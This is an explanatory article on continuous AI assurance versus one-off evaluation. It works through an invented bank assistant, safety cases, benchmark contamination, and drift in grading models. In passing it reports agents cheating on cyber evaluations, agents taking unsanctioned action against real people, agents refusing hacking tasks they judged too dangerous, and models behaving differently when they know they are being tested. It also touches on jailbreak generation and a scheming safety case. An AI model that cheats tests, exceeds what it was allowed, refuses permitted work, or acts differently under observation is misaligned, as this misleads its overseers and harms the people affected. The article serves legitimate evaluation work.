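# Continuous AI assurance compared with one-off model evaluation

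## What an evaluation shows and what assurance has to show

An AI evaluation tests a model or system under set conditions and produces a result. A developer may give a language model ten thousand exam questions and report the share it gets right, or pay specialists to spend a week trying to make it break its rules. A one-off evaluation describes one version on one set of tests on one date. People then rely on the system for months or years, while the supplier updates the model, the organisation running it adds features and users find new things to ask. Continuous assurance is the attempt to keep a claim about the system justified throughout that time. The people responsible renew the evidence on a schedule and after changes, and they revise or withdraw the claim when the evidence stops supporting it.

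The gap between test and use comes partly from how companies build these models. They usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). The model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) stay fixed while customers use it, so an evaluation can stay accurate for as long as that version is in service. But outsiders learn little about how often a company replaces one version with another, and the product around a frozen model can change every week.

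### The basic terms

Evaluators have many diagnostic tools, which are instruments that produce a reading about a model or system. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In a red-team exercise, people attack the system on purpose. A drift detector compares recent inputs or outputs with older ones. In a log review, people read the records of real use.

Assurance means giving someone else justified confidence in a stated claim about a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* notes that the term came from accountancy. An auditor's opinion, for example, lets an investor use a company's figures without redoing the books. Assurance need not come from an outsider, and the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes firms that develop AI among those who can provide it. Military testing separates the roles more clearly. In *Testing and Evaluation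 of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), evaluation means applying judgment to test data against stated criteria, and an authority that is usually outside the test organisation makes the final determination.

An assurance framework is a standard, law or company policy that sets out which claims need support, what checks must support them, how often, and who must carry them out. Under *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), for example, a team writes an assurance plan, carries out assessments, analyses the results, and must then obtain formal acceptance of the top-level claim before the system counts as assured. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, is stricter about each requirement, which has to state the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment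 of uncertainty. A published benchmark score often comes with little more than the method and the version.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its three parts. The claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. The evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. It is the easiest part to leave out, because a good test result next to a reassuring claim looks complete without it.

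### A bank's assistant, as an example

In an invented example, a bank runs a customer assistant on a hosted model, which an outside provider operates on its own servers and the bank pays to use. The bank has written the assistant's instructions and connected it to account records so that logged-in customers can ask about a payment. The assistant handles one million conversations a month. The bank claims that the assistant discloses another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations.

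At that volume, the ceiling is ten conversations a month. Somebody at the bank must therefore have decided that a few disclosures are tolerable and ten are too many, which is a judgment about harm that nobody can derive from a test.

Suppose the bank ran 300,000 simulated conversations before launch, many of them attempts to reach other people's accounts, and found no disclosure. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence. Srivastava (2026) uses this formula in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test results to deployment decisions, to show that a limit of 1 in 10 requires 29 trials without a failure and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. With 300,000 trials, the limit is just under 1 in 100,000.

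The argument has to explain why a result about simulated conversations holds for real ones. It needs at least these steps:

- The simulated conversations resemble those that customers hold, hostile ones included.
- Whoever or whatever read the transcripts would have recognised a disclosure.
- The assistant under test is the assistant now in use, with the same model version, the same instructions and the same access to records.

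Any of these can be false while the test report remains accurate. This paragraph leaves aside the first two, since whether a tool's output supports a safety claim at all is a hard question of its own. The tested assistant stops matching the running one when the provider replaces the model, but the test report stays the same. Lee and colleagues list this among the reasons older safety-case practice fits AI badly, because the system's owner cannot freeze the configuration if a third party's model may be updated without notice and outside the owner's control.

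### Where safety cases come from

The older practice developed around fixed installations. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces it to British nuclear licensing. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a plant needs a licence to operate, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Chemical plants followed after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974 and a major accident at Seveso in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive. British regulations of 1984 then required manufacturers to set out in writing how a major accident could happen on their site and what they were doing to prevent it. The offshore oil industry came later, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and regulations of 1992 put some of his principal recommendations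 into law, according to the British safety regulator's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995).

In all these regimes, the operator writes the case because it creates the risk and knows the plant best, and a regulator with the power to stop the operation challenges it. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six UK industries and described a general move from rules that prescribe particular equipment or procedures to goals that the operator must show it has met. They also found that industries expect operators to keep the case up to date, so continuous upkeep is older than its use in AI.

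Another worry is that people will produce the document instead of thinking about safety. Critics cited by Sujan and colleagues said poor safety-case practice had contributed to accidents by encouraging a "tick-box" approach, and there was little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool. Wilkinson, who favoured the method, reported that inspectors found poorly run installations whose safety cases described conditions as rather better than they were.

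*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, was the main early proposal for applying safety cases to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It gave a case four components, which were objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues insisted that a safety case is an argument about outcomes, so a list of the good practices a developer followed is not enough. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. Their sketch of a case for an imaginary model included an expiry rule. It allowed a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for a set amount of further training, after which the developer would have to write a new case. They acknowledged that the methodology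 was at an early stage.

Developers have since published safety cases, but the expiry rule is still weak. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or meant it only as research. The paper recommends that reviewers obtain a stated and justified period of validity, and that the case itself explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. It gives this reason: the argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, but some of those abilities also make a product more useful, so the company would be working to add them.

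### The two approaches side by side

Srivastava starts by observing that a decision to deploy concerns a configured system, meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and operating context. Much of the contrast in the table below follows from this. The left-hand column describes an evaluation without a surrounding framework.

| | One-off evaluation | Continuous assurance |
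|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Usually a model, sometimes one version of a whole system, on chosen tests | The system in its setting: model, instructions, data access, safeguards and users |
| Period the result covers | The date of the test, with no stated end | A stated period, cut short if something the evidence depends on changes |
| What makes it lapse | No formal rule; readers must notice for themselves that the version or the use has changed | An expiry date, a relevant change, or a finding from live use that casts doubt on the claim |
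| What happens on a bad result | The developer may fix, delay or release anyway; the test obliges no one | A response fixed beforehand, such as narrower use, repair and retest, or shutdown |
| Who answers for it | The evaluator, for the quality of the test | A named person who authorises use up to a date and must decide again when evidence lapses |

Continuous assurance still consists largely of dated, one-off tests, but it adds rules for using them. In Srivastava's scheme, each authorisation names who gave it and when it expires, and an expired authorisation counts as none. When evidence expires or becomes unfavourable, the person in charge can restrict the system to bounded conditions, escalate the decision, order a repair with an independent retest, or stop the system. The scheme is a specification by one independent researcher, who states that nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.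 It is useful here mainly because it spells out duties that looser accounts leave implicit.

### Why a weekly benchmark is not enough

The bank could run the same 1,000-prompt benchmark every Monday, which is certainly better than never testing again. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, argues for continuous evaluation because providers quietly update models, so a system that passes today may fail tomorrow even if the customer's own code hasn't changed. It treats one passing run as weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks as strong evidence.

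Four perfect Mondays are weak evidence that the assistant stays within the bank's permitted disclosure rate. If it were disclosing data in 1 conversation in 10,000, ten times that rate, four runs of 1,000 fresh prompts would still all come back clean about two times in three, while the bank would be exposing customers' data in about a hundred conversations a month. Reusing the same thousand prompts makes the evidence weaker still, because the later runs mostly repeat the earlier ones and never test a route to disclosure that the prompts omit. The four Mondays do support a narrower but useful claim, that the assistant's behaviour on those prompts has not visibly changed.

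So the bank first needs a claim, because the claim determines what to test and how much testing is enough. It also needs a rule for when evidence lapses. If the provider installs a new model on Tuesday, Monday's score no longer applies to the assistant in use, and the bank has no relevant score for six days unless the update triggers a test. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls more generally for connecting each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid. Finally, someone with the authority to restrict the assistant must be required to review falling scores and decide what to do, because detecting a decline doesn't by itself protect customers.

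Such rules can also save work. Srivastava says continuous assurance does not require rerunning every test all the time, since evidence has "a validity period, not a refresh rate". The bank's disclosure test results still hold if it changes the colour of the chat window, but they are out of date as soon as it lets the assistant read joint accounts, however recent they are. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research literature, found arrangements of this kind in safety-critical fields, where monitoring a system in use can prompt new evidence and a fresh safety evaluation. The review calls this continuous recertification.

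### What a regulator found in banks and insurers

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees, looked at a selected group of the largest. Although these firms have audit departments and supervisors, APRA (2026) reported in a letter to the industry dated 30 April 2026 that they relied on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which it judged "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly catch drift, bias or a failing control. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, so assurance often lagged behind deployment. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations.

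The letter gives no counts, so "few" could mean two firms or ten, and a selected group of large institutions may not resemble the rest of the industry. The phrase about models that learn and adapt does not quite fit the bank's assistant, because a hosted language model with frozen weights does not learn from its customers and changes when the provider changes it. The letter is still better evidence of actual practice than a framework that describes what firms ought to do, because it reports what a supervisor saw inside the firms it oversees.

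APRA now expects risk assessments before deployment and throughout a system's life, with continuous monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is. Standards bodies are moving the same way. A European technical specification of January 2026 would replace one-off audits with an automated cycle of evidence-gathering. *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, from the audit firm BABL AI, connects the specification with APRA's letter.

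For a firm like the invented bank, APRA's most practical finding may be the one about contracts. The regulator saw limited evidence of terms covering audit rights, incident notification, or updates to the supplier's model. A bank can have a rule that its evidence lapses whenever the model changes, but if the provider has no obligation to announce changes, the bank will have to detect them through its own monitoring.

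## The diagnostic tools, what each measures and how its readings go out of date

The bank can use several kinds of diagnostic tools to detect an unannounced change of model. The tools differ in what they measure, how much they cost to repeat and how much human work each run takes. Their readings can also go out of date, even if the assistant doesn't change.

### Benchmarks and behavioural tests

*Inspect*, an open-source toolkit from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how evaluators usually build a capability benchmark, which tests what a system can do. A dataset holds the samples, each with an input and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. A solver gets an output from the model, in the simplest case by sending it the input and collecting the reply. A scorer then compares the output with the target, and the result is usually the share of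 samples the model gets right. In one of Inspect's teaching examples, the inputs are short stories in which people move boots and sweaters around a house, and the model has to work out where somebody will look for them.

Repeating a test takes computing time but hardly any human time, and evaluators can reduce the computing time too. *AI Safety Assurance*, an online guide for developers, recommends cut-down versions of well-known benchmarks. UK AISI has also released optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough, according to *Updates on AISI's work*.

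Benchmark scores are easy to misread because they depend on the test's settings as well as on the model. UK AISI found that the measured capability of agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) changes when evaluators raise the limit on how much computing the agents may use. In July 2026 it also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some passes are not genuine. Failures can also reflect an agent's unwillingness to do a task rather than its inability. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 40 hacking challenges on which performance was unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found several in which the agent had declined to take key steps, often because it considered them too dangerous.

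Behavioural tests measure what a system tends to do, such as refuse a harmful request, admit to being an AI or flatter the user. The evaluator supplies prompts, defines the behaviour and counts how often it occurs. The bank's 300,000 simulated conversations were a test of this kind. The count depends on how the prompts are worded. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic (eager to please) a model is. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

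The evaluator must also be able to spot the behaviour. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but missed clear refusals that were worded differently. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. They needed the intermediate categories because a model can refuse at first and comply later.

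### Red-teaming

In a red-team exercise, the attackers choose a result they want, such as seeing a stranger's account balance, and try anything that might produce it. They report the attacks that worked, with transcripts and sometimes a success rate per attempt. The bank can save every successful attack and rerun them all overnight after an update. But a clean rerun shows only that the old attacks no longer work, so somebody still has to invent new ones. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. A clean result from January would not show whether a system could resist jailbreaks generated this way.

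Skilled attackers are the main expense, and what they find depends on how long they have. The same is true of all outside testers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. If such a short search finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the system is sound or the testers ran out of time.

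### Robustness, fairness and the model's internals

A robustness suite takes inputs that the system handles correctly, alters them in ways that ought to make no difference, such as adding typing errors or rephrasing the question, and measures how much performance drops. A fairness suite measures the gap between the answers when a detail such as the customer's name or sex is changed, or between error rates for different groups of people. Both can run automatically once people have decided which differences ought to matter, but that decision is the weak point. For example, an assistant that gives a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old identical advice about overdrafts would score well on a naive age-fairness test even though it serves its customers badly.

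*AI Safety Assurance* criticises existing fairness benchmarks for ignoring context, and points to DiffAware, a newer suite by Wang and colleagues that tests whether a model treats groups differently only when it should. The guide also describes a financial-services firm that can compile the data for its fairness checks only once a quarter because of anti-discrimination rules, so a fairness reading may be three months old.

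Researchers can also look inside the model. A common method is to record its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt, on examples that people have labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive. The researchers then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart, and use it to score new responses. Rerunning the probe takes little compute, but when the model's weights change, researchers need to fit a new probe or at least recheck the old one. A probe can also mislead by detecting something that happened to correlate with the label, such as the topic of the deceptive examples. The bank cannot use this tool because the provider holds the weights.

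### Grading models, logs and incident reports

Increasingly, another language model grades these outputs, a method researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The grading model receives a transcript and a rubric (a written scoring guide) and returns a label or a score. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the price of one call at $0.000195 for a small grading model and $0.00156 for a strong one, assuming about 600 tokens (word fragments) of input and 30 of output. At those prices, the bank could grade all of its million monthly conversations for about $195 with the small model or $1,560 with the strong one, though real conversations may well be longer and so cost more.

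Grading models can favour longer answers and answers from themselves or similar models. Dubois and colleagues add that graders sometimes continue the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report content that is not there. Requiring the grader to cite the lines it relies on reduces these false claims and makes them easier to check.

Log review uses such graders, keyword searches and human reading to examine records of real or simulated use. Dubois and colleagues, from UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation nonprofit METR and several other groups, set out a procedure for it. Reviewers first define the purpose, put the logs in a searchable database and read some by hand, a step Dubois and colleagues admit is tempting to skip. They then turn the question into signals that a scanner (any automated pattern-finder) can detect, build the scanner and check it against human labels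 before analysing the results. UK AISI has analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own testing exercises to supplement pass rates with detail on how agents behave and fail.

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody designed a test for. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, UK AISI discovered that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. But incident reports are a poor measure of how often failures happen, because they include only what someone noticed and reported. For example, a bank customer who briefly sees a stranger's payment may not report it.

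| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Cost of a repeat run | How it typically misleads | Can it run automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | Tasks with answers or checks | Share of tasks passed | Computing time | Leaked items, wrong answer keys and cheating distort the score; a refusal looks like inability | Yes |
| Behavioural or refusal test | Prompts and a definition of the behaviour | Rate of the behaviour | Computing time and grading | The rate may hold only for that wording | Yes, once people have written the prompts |
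| Red-teaming | A goal, access and attackers | Successful attacks, sometimes a success rate | Specialist time; replays are cheap | Finding nothing may reflect a short or weak search | Replays and some attacks; people still needed for new ideas |
| Robustness or fairness suite | Altered inputs, or results by group | A drop in performance, or a gap | Computing time; collecting group data may be slow | Someone misjudged which differences should matter | Yes, after that judgment |
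| Analysis of internals | Weights and labelled examples | A score per response | Low for the same weights; more for new ones | A probe may track the topic instead of the behaviour | Scoring yes; fitting and interpretation need researchers |
| Grading by another model | A transcript and a rubric | A label or score | A fraction of a cent per short item | Bias towards long or familiar answers; scores move when the grader changes | Yes, with human checks |
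| Log and incident review | Records of use, complaints, staff reports | Described failures and counts | Scanning is cheap; reading takes hours | It misses what nobody logged, noticed or looked for | Scanning yes; reading needs people |

### Inspect and Moonshot in 2026

Repeating tests for years requires tools that somebody maintains, and Inspect appears to be well maintained. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that in June 2026 Inspect had more than 240 contributors to its main package and more than 200 ready-made evaluations in its companion collection. METR has built its own evaluation platform on top of Inspect, and Apollo Research retired its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. The playbook covers the surrounding infrastructure, such as where to run untrusted code and how to audit calls to model providers. UK AISI has since released Transect,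 which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Singapore's counterpart comes from the AI Verify Foundation, whose original AI Verify toolkit tests conventional predictive models for fairness and robustness. Its *Moonshot* tool combines benchmarks and red-teaming for applications that use language models. *Moonshot* can also run safety tests automatically whenever a company deploys a new model or update, which is close to what the bank needs. According to its package page, *Moonshot* is at version 0.4.10 and the developers have not yet tested it on Python releases later than 3.11. The *aiverify-foundation/moonshot* entry in Good First Issue, an index of open-source projects, lists the last code change as 11 December 2025. The entry dates from 14 December, so it does not show whether work continued in 2026. The bank would want to check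 for recent releases before building a regular process on *Moonshot*.

Updating a toolkit changes the measurement. According to UK AISI, earlier joint exercises between governments' AI institutes showed that small changes in method can have a large effect on results.

### How benchmarks wear out

Developers train models on public text and code that may include a benchmark's questions and answers. When it does, the score partly measures memory, a problem known as contamination. Benchmarks can also saturate, which happens when the best models all score too close to the top for the test to distinguish them. Some answer keys are also wrong, and this matters more as scores rise because faulty items make up a growing share of the remaining failures. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding ability, had all three problems.

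SWE-bench takes its problems from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

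OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem's tests required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned, and this caused many correct fixes to fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1% had other faults.

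The 59.4% fault rate applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 without cheating, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models were already at 81%.

Some models had probably passed faulty items partly from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's reasoning included the recollection that the real project had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, looking for signs that they had seen the material. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers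 and might have revealed them, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this. OpenAI published the striking transcripts and gives no overall rate of contamination, but the transcripts are enough to show that the items had leaked.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks. Others had been making similar changes. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the center switched its dashboard to the new test to get a clearer signal. About five months after OpenAI made its recommendation, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) withdrew it, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

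This second audit covered the whole public set. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final judgment, confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of all tasks). Panels of five engineers marked 249 as broken (34.1%). The reviewers found some tests too strict and others so thin that an incomplete fix would pass. The engineers saw thin tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' figure.

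Frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on those tasks in eight months. If at least 27% of the tasks were broken, then at least 7% were both broken and passed, and nobody can tell from the score what those passes show about the models' ability. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%, which is lower but excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

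Saturation is common well beyond coding. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) analysed 60 benchmarks and found that a benchmark's age and scale strongly predict whether it still separates the leading models. Keeping the test set private had limited effect. Models also reach the ceiling by getting better at the task, which a private test set does not prevent.

The bank's private test is less likely to leak than a public benchmark, but its answer key can still go out of date. Suppose the key marks any reply that mentions a spouse's payments as a breach. Once the bank lets the assistant read joint accounts, some of those replies become correct, but the test still marks them as breaches.

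### When the grading model changes

A hosted grading model, like a hosted assistant, can change without notice. Suppose the bank grades replies for helpfulness and 10% fall below the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve and a new grader scores every reply 0.45 standard deviations lower, the failure rate rises to about 20% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The figure of 0.45 comes from a real replacement, that of GPT-5.4 by GPT-5.5. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models grade the same machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on a test set of 48 proposals, and 0.73 stricter on a larger pool. But Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5, so newer models are not stricter in general. The larger of two DeepSeek models was also more lenient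 than the smaller.

An average can hide a change in how a grader ranks items. Zhang and Yang write a grader's score as s = g(w·z + b), where z is the grader's assessment of an item on each criterion, w is the weight of each criterion, b is an offset and g converts the result to the final scale. If only b changes, all scores shift together and the evaluator can correct for it, but if the weights change, items change rank and no conversion table can restore the old order. The weights seem to have changed between Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, since Gemma 4 was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones.

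If g flattens, the grader stops distinguishing between items. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed from version 3.1. Its written explanations remained specific to each proposal, so a person who read a few of them would have seen nothing wrong. The scores did not collapse when the same model graded code reviews, so the bank could not rely on someone else's check of the same grader.

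A grader can also become unreliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed grader and human evaluators as the stream of cases changes. For example, new products bring new kinds of questions, which last year's rubric may not fit. *PromptOps* induced such drift in experiments and found that repeatedly adjusting the grader's instructions could recover performance. The effectiveness and cost of these adjustments varied with the grading model, the adjustment method and the timing.

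### Remedies and their costs

Held-out items, which evaluators write themselves and never publish, are the main defence against contamination. They are expensive to use. For GDPval, OpenAI pays experts to write the tasks and trained reviewers to grade the answers. Private items also need replacing, because a hosted model's provider may see them each time a customer runs the test. Reviewing test items is costly too, and it can miss faults. In 2024, three engineers checked each problem for SWE-bench Verified, which took more than 5,000 reviews, but the faults in the benchmark remained. OpenAI now finds flaws more cheaply with the help of AI agents, but in its audit of SWE-bench Pro the agents were less likely than the engineers to mark a task as broken.

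A fixed reference model helps the evaluator tell a change in the test from a change in the system. The evaluator downloads a model whose weights are public, keeps that exact copy and runs it alongside the system at every test. If both scores fall together, the likely cause is the test software or the grader. This requires a second run each time and somewhere to host the model. The method cannot reveal contamination, because the frozen copy never trains on the leaked items. To detect contamination, the evaluator has to compare the system's progress on public items with its progress on private ones. To check the grader alone, storing a few hundred old outputs and grading them again takes fewer resources.

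Locking the grader's version removes one source of change, but providers retire old versions. Zhang and Yang point out that a dated version on a provider's server is a weaker guarantee than a copy of the weights. Locking also means forgoing improvements. Dubois and colleagues advise using the most recent and capable models as graders, since they tend to follow complex rubrics better, and revalidating the whole set-up whenever the model changes. Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before any switch, using items from the same field. The evaluator rejects the new grader if its scores have bunched together, regrades everything or keeps the old grader if the order has changed, and recalibrates if only the scale has shifted. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds by convention after seeing some of their data, and describe them as a proposal.

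All of this ultimately depends on human labels. Li's method uses a fixed set of items that people have scored once and the current grader rescores at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these items, so a growing gap between the grader's scores and the human labels suggests that the grader has changed. To decide when the gap is too large, Li treats each new score as a bet. Let *g* be the grader's score minus the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let *q* be the average of *g* at the start. A running total begins at 1, and each new score multiplies it by 1 + λ(*q* − *g*), where λ is a stake that depends only on earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, this factor averages 1. If the grader becomes harsher, *g* tends to fall below *q* and the total grows. A second total detects leniency in the same way, so five scoring criteria require ten totals. An alarm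 goes off when any total reaches 100. If the grader hasn't changed, the chance of an alarm is at most 10%, however long the checks continue.

Li tested the method by replacing one Gemini model with another in simulated streams of 1,200 items. With 200 labelled items and a check after every five stream items, it detected the replacement in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 labelled items and a check after every 20, it detected only 4 of 60 on each dataset. A small set of labels may therefore give little protection against a modest shift. At Li's prices, grading 200 items once costs about 31 cents, and human labelling accounts for nearly all of the total cost.

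Old labels don't help with new kinds of cases. *PromptOps* gives this as a reason to collect fresh feedback, and *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working routine. Each week, people label about 300 explanations from a recommendation system, with extra weight on newer titles. The LLM grader passes if its agreement with the majority falls within a band that depends on how much the human raters disagree with each other. It passed every week of a large online trial. The allowance for disagreement is fair, but it lowers the standard in weeks when the raters disagree more. Reading the explanations each week was still useful because it repeatedly revealed failures that the agreement figures missed and that required changes to the rubric.

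The bank would have to adapt that routine, because 300 labels a week adds up to 15,600 a year and a random sample would almost never include the failure the bank cares about. If 1 in 100,000 conversations contains a disclosure, a weekly sample of 300 would include one in about three weeks out of a thousand. Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broad scanner first, then reviewing what it flags and a sample of what it doesn't, and adding synthetic examples when real ones are too rare. The bank could write a hundred conversations in which the assistant reveals someone else's data, mix them with ordinary ones and see how many the grader catches.

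## How assurance frameworks turn requirements into repeated checks

Once the bank has a grader it trusts, it still has to decide which results count as a pass, how often to collect them and what to do when one fails. An assurance framework settles these points in advance. The most complete worked model is ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as European standards organisations. Under its method, people agree at the start on what to measure and what counts as a pass, and software then repeats the measurements and updates the system's status. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, says on its page about the method, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, that conventional audits typically come every six to twelve months.

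ETSI (2026) launched its voluntary method on 27 January to support the EU AI Act's duties to monitor systems after sale, and the specification states that the Act does not require it. The specification's two worked examples use invented companies to explain how to build a cycle of repeated checks, but there are no results yet from real use to show how well one works.

### From a law to a number

The first step is scoping, in which the provider of the AI system gathers every requirement that applies to the system, from laws and standards to contracts and internal policies, into one document called the conformity specification. Where requirements conflict, law outranks harmonised standards (European standards that fill in the technical detail of a law), and these outrank industry practice and internal policy. ETSI allows only requirements that can be measured with a metric and that an auditor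 can check continuously. This keeps the document usable but makes it hard to include requirements such as a duty to treat customers with respect.

For the bank, the document would contain data-protection law and the bank's own ceiling of 1 disclosure in 100,000 conversations. The law ranks higher and does not allow ten disclosures a month. Even below the ceiling, the bank may have to report each disclosure as an incident. The ceiling only determines when the bank's claim is false.

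The provider then translates the requirements into measurements, which ETSI calls operationalisation. The provider names the qualities that matter, such as privacy or accuracy, and lists the risks to each. From these risks it derives specific requirements with metrics, and it defines how to measure each metric. Every requirement needs a stated frequency, every metric needs a unit, and any pass mark must be justified by the intended use. The provider must also identify the sources of uncertainty in each measurement, including any AI in the measuring tool, so the bank would have to account for its grading model.

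The assessment does not cover risks that the provider accepts. The bank might accept the risk of disclosures between spouses because its assistant can read only individual accounts. When the assistant gains access to joint accounts, that reasoning no longer holds, but no scheduled measurement would detect the problem.

In one of ETSI's examples, which is close to the bank's case, an assistant summarises support tickets and drafts replies. The requirement is that no personal data appear in clear text in its answers or logs. A scanner checks for this weekly and whenever a new version goes live, using a model to find names and pattern matching to find email addresses and phone numbers. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which the scanner detects personal data, and the threshold is 0.5%. In the sample report the share is 0.3%, so the system passes.

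The requirement allows no personal data, but the threshold allows one item in 200. ETSI explains that a threshold of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. But a reading of 0.3% could consist entirely of false alarms or entirely of leaks, and the system would pass either way. The sample report also gives no sample size. If 0.3% meant 3 detections in 1,000 outputs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.9%, well past the threshold. Since the figure covers a month of weekly checks, it could also be the average of three weeks at 0.1% and one at 0.9%.

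The bank could not borrow this threshold. At one million conversations a month, 0.5% would permit 5,000 disclosures, 500 times the bank's ceiling.

The bank needs a stricter rule and probably two measurements. Before each release, it runs its 300,000 simulated conversations and requires that none contain a disclosure. In live use, a scanner reads every conversation and staff check whatever it flags. There are about 230,000 conversations a week, so an assistant exactly at the ceiling would produce 2.3 disclosures a week on average. If three or more disclosures count as a failed week, an assistant at half the ceiling would still fail about 11% of weeks by chance, or roughly six a year. An assistant at double the ceiling would fail about 84% of weeks, provided the scanner catches every disclosure. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more weeks in which the assistant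 is over the ceiling. ETSI leaves the choice of threshold to the bank and requires the bank to justify it.

### One approval, many cycles

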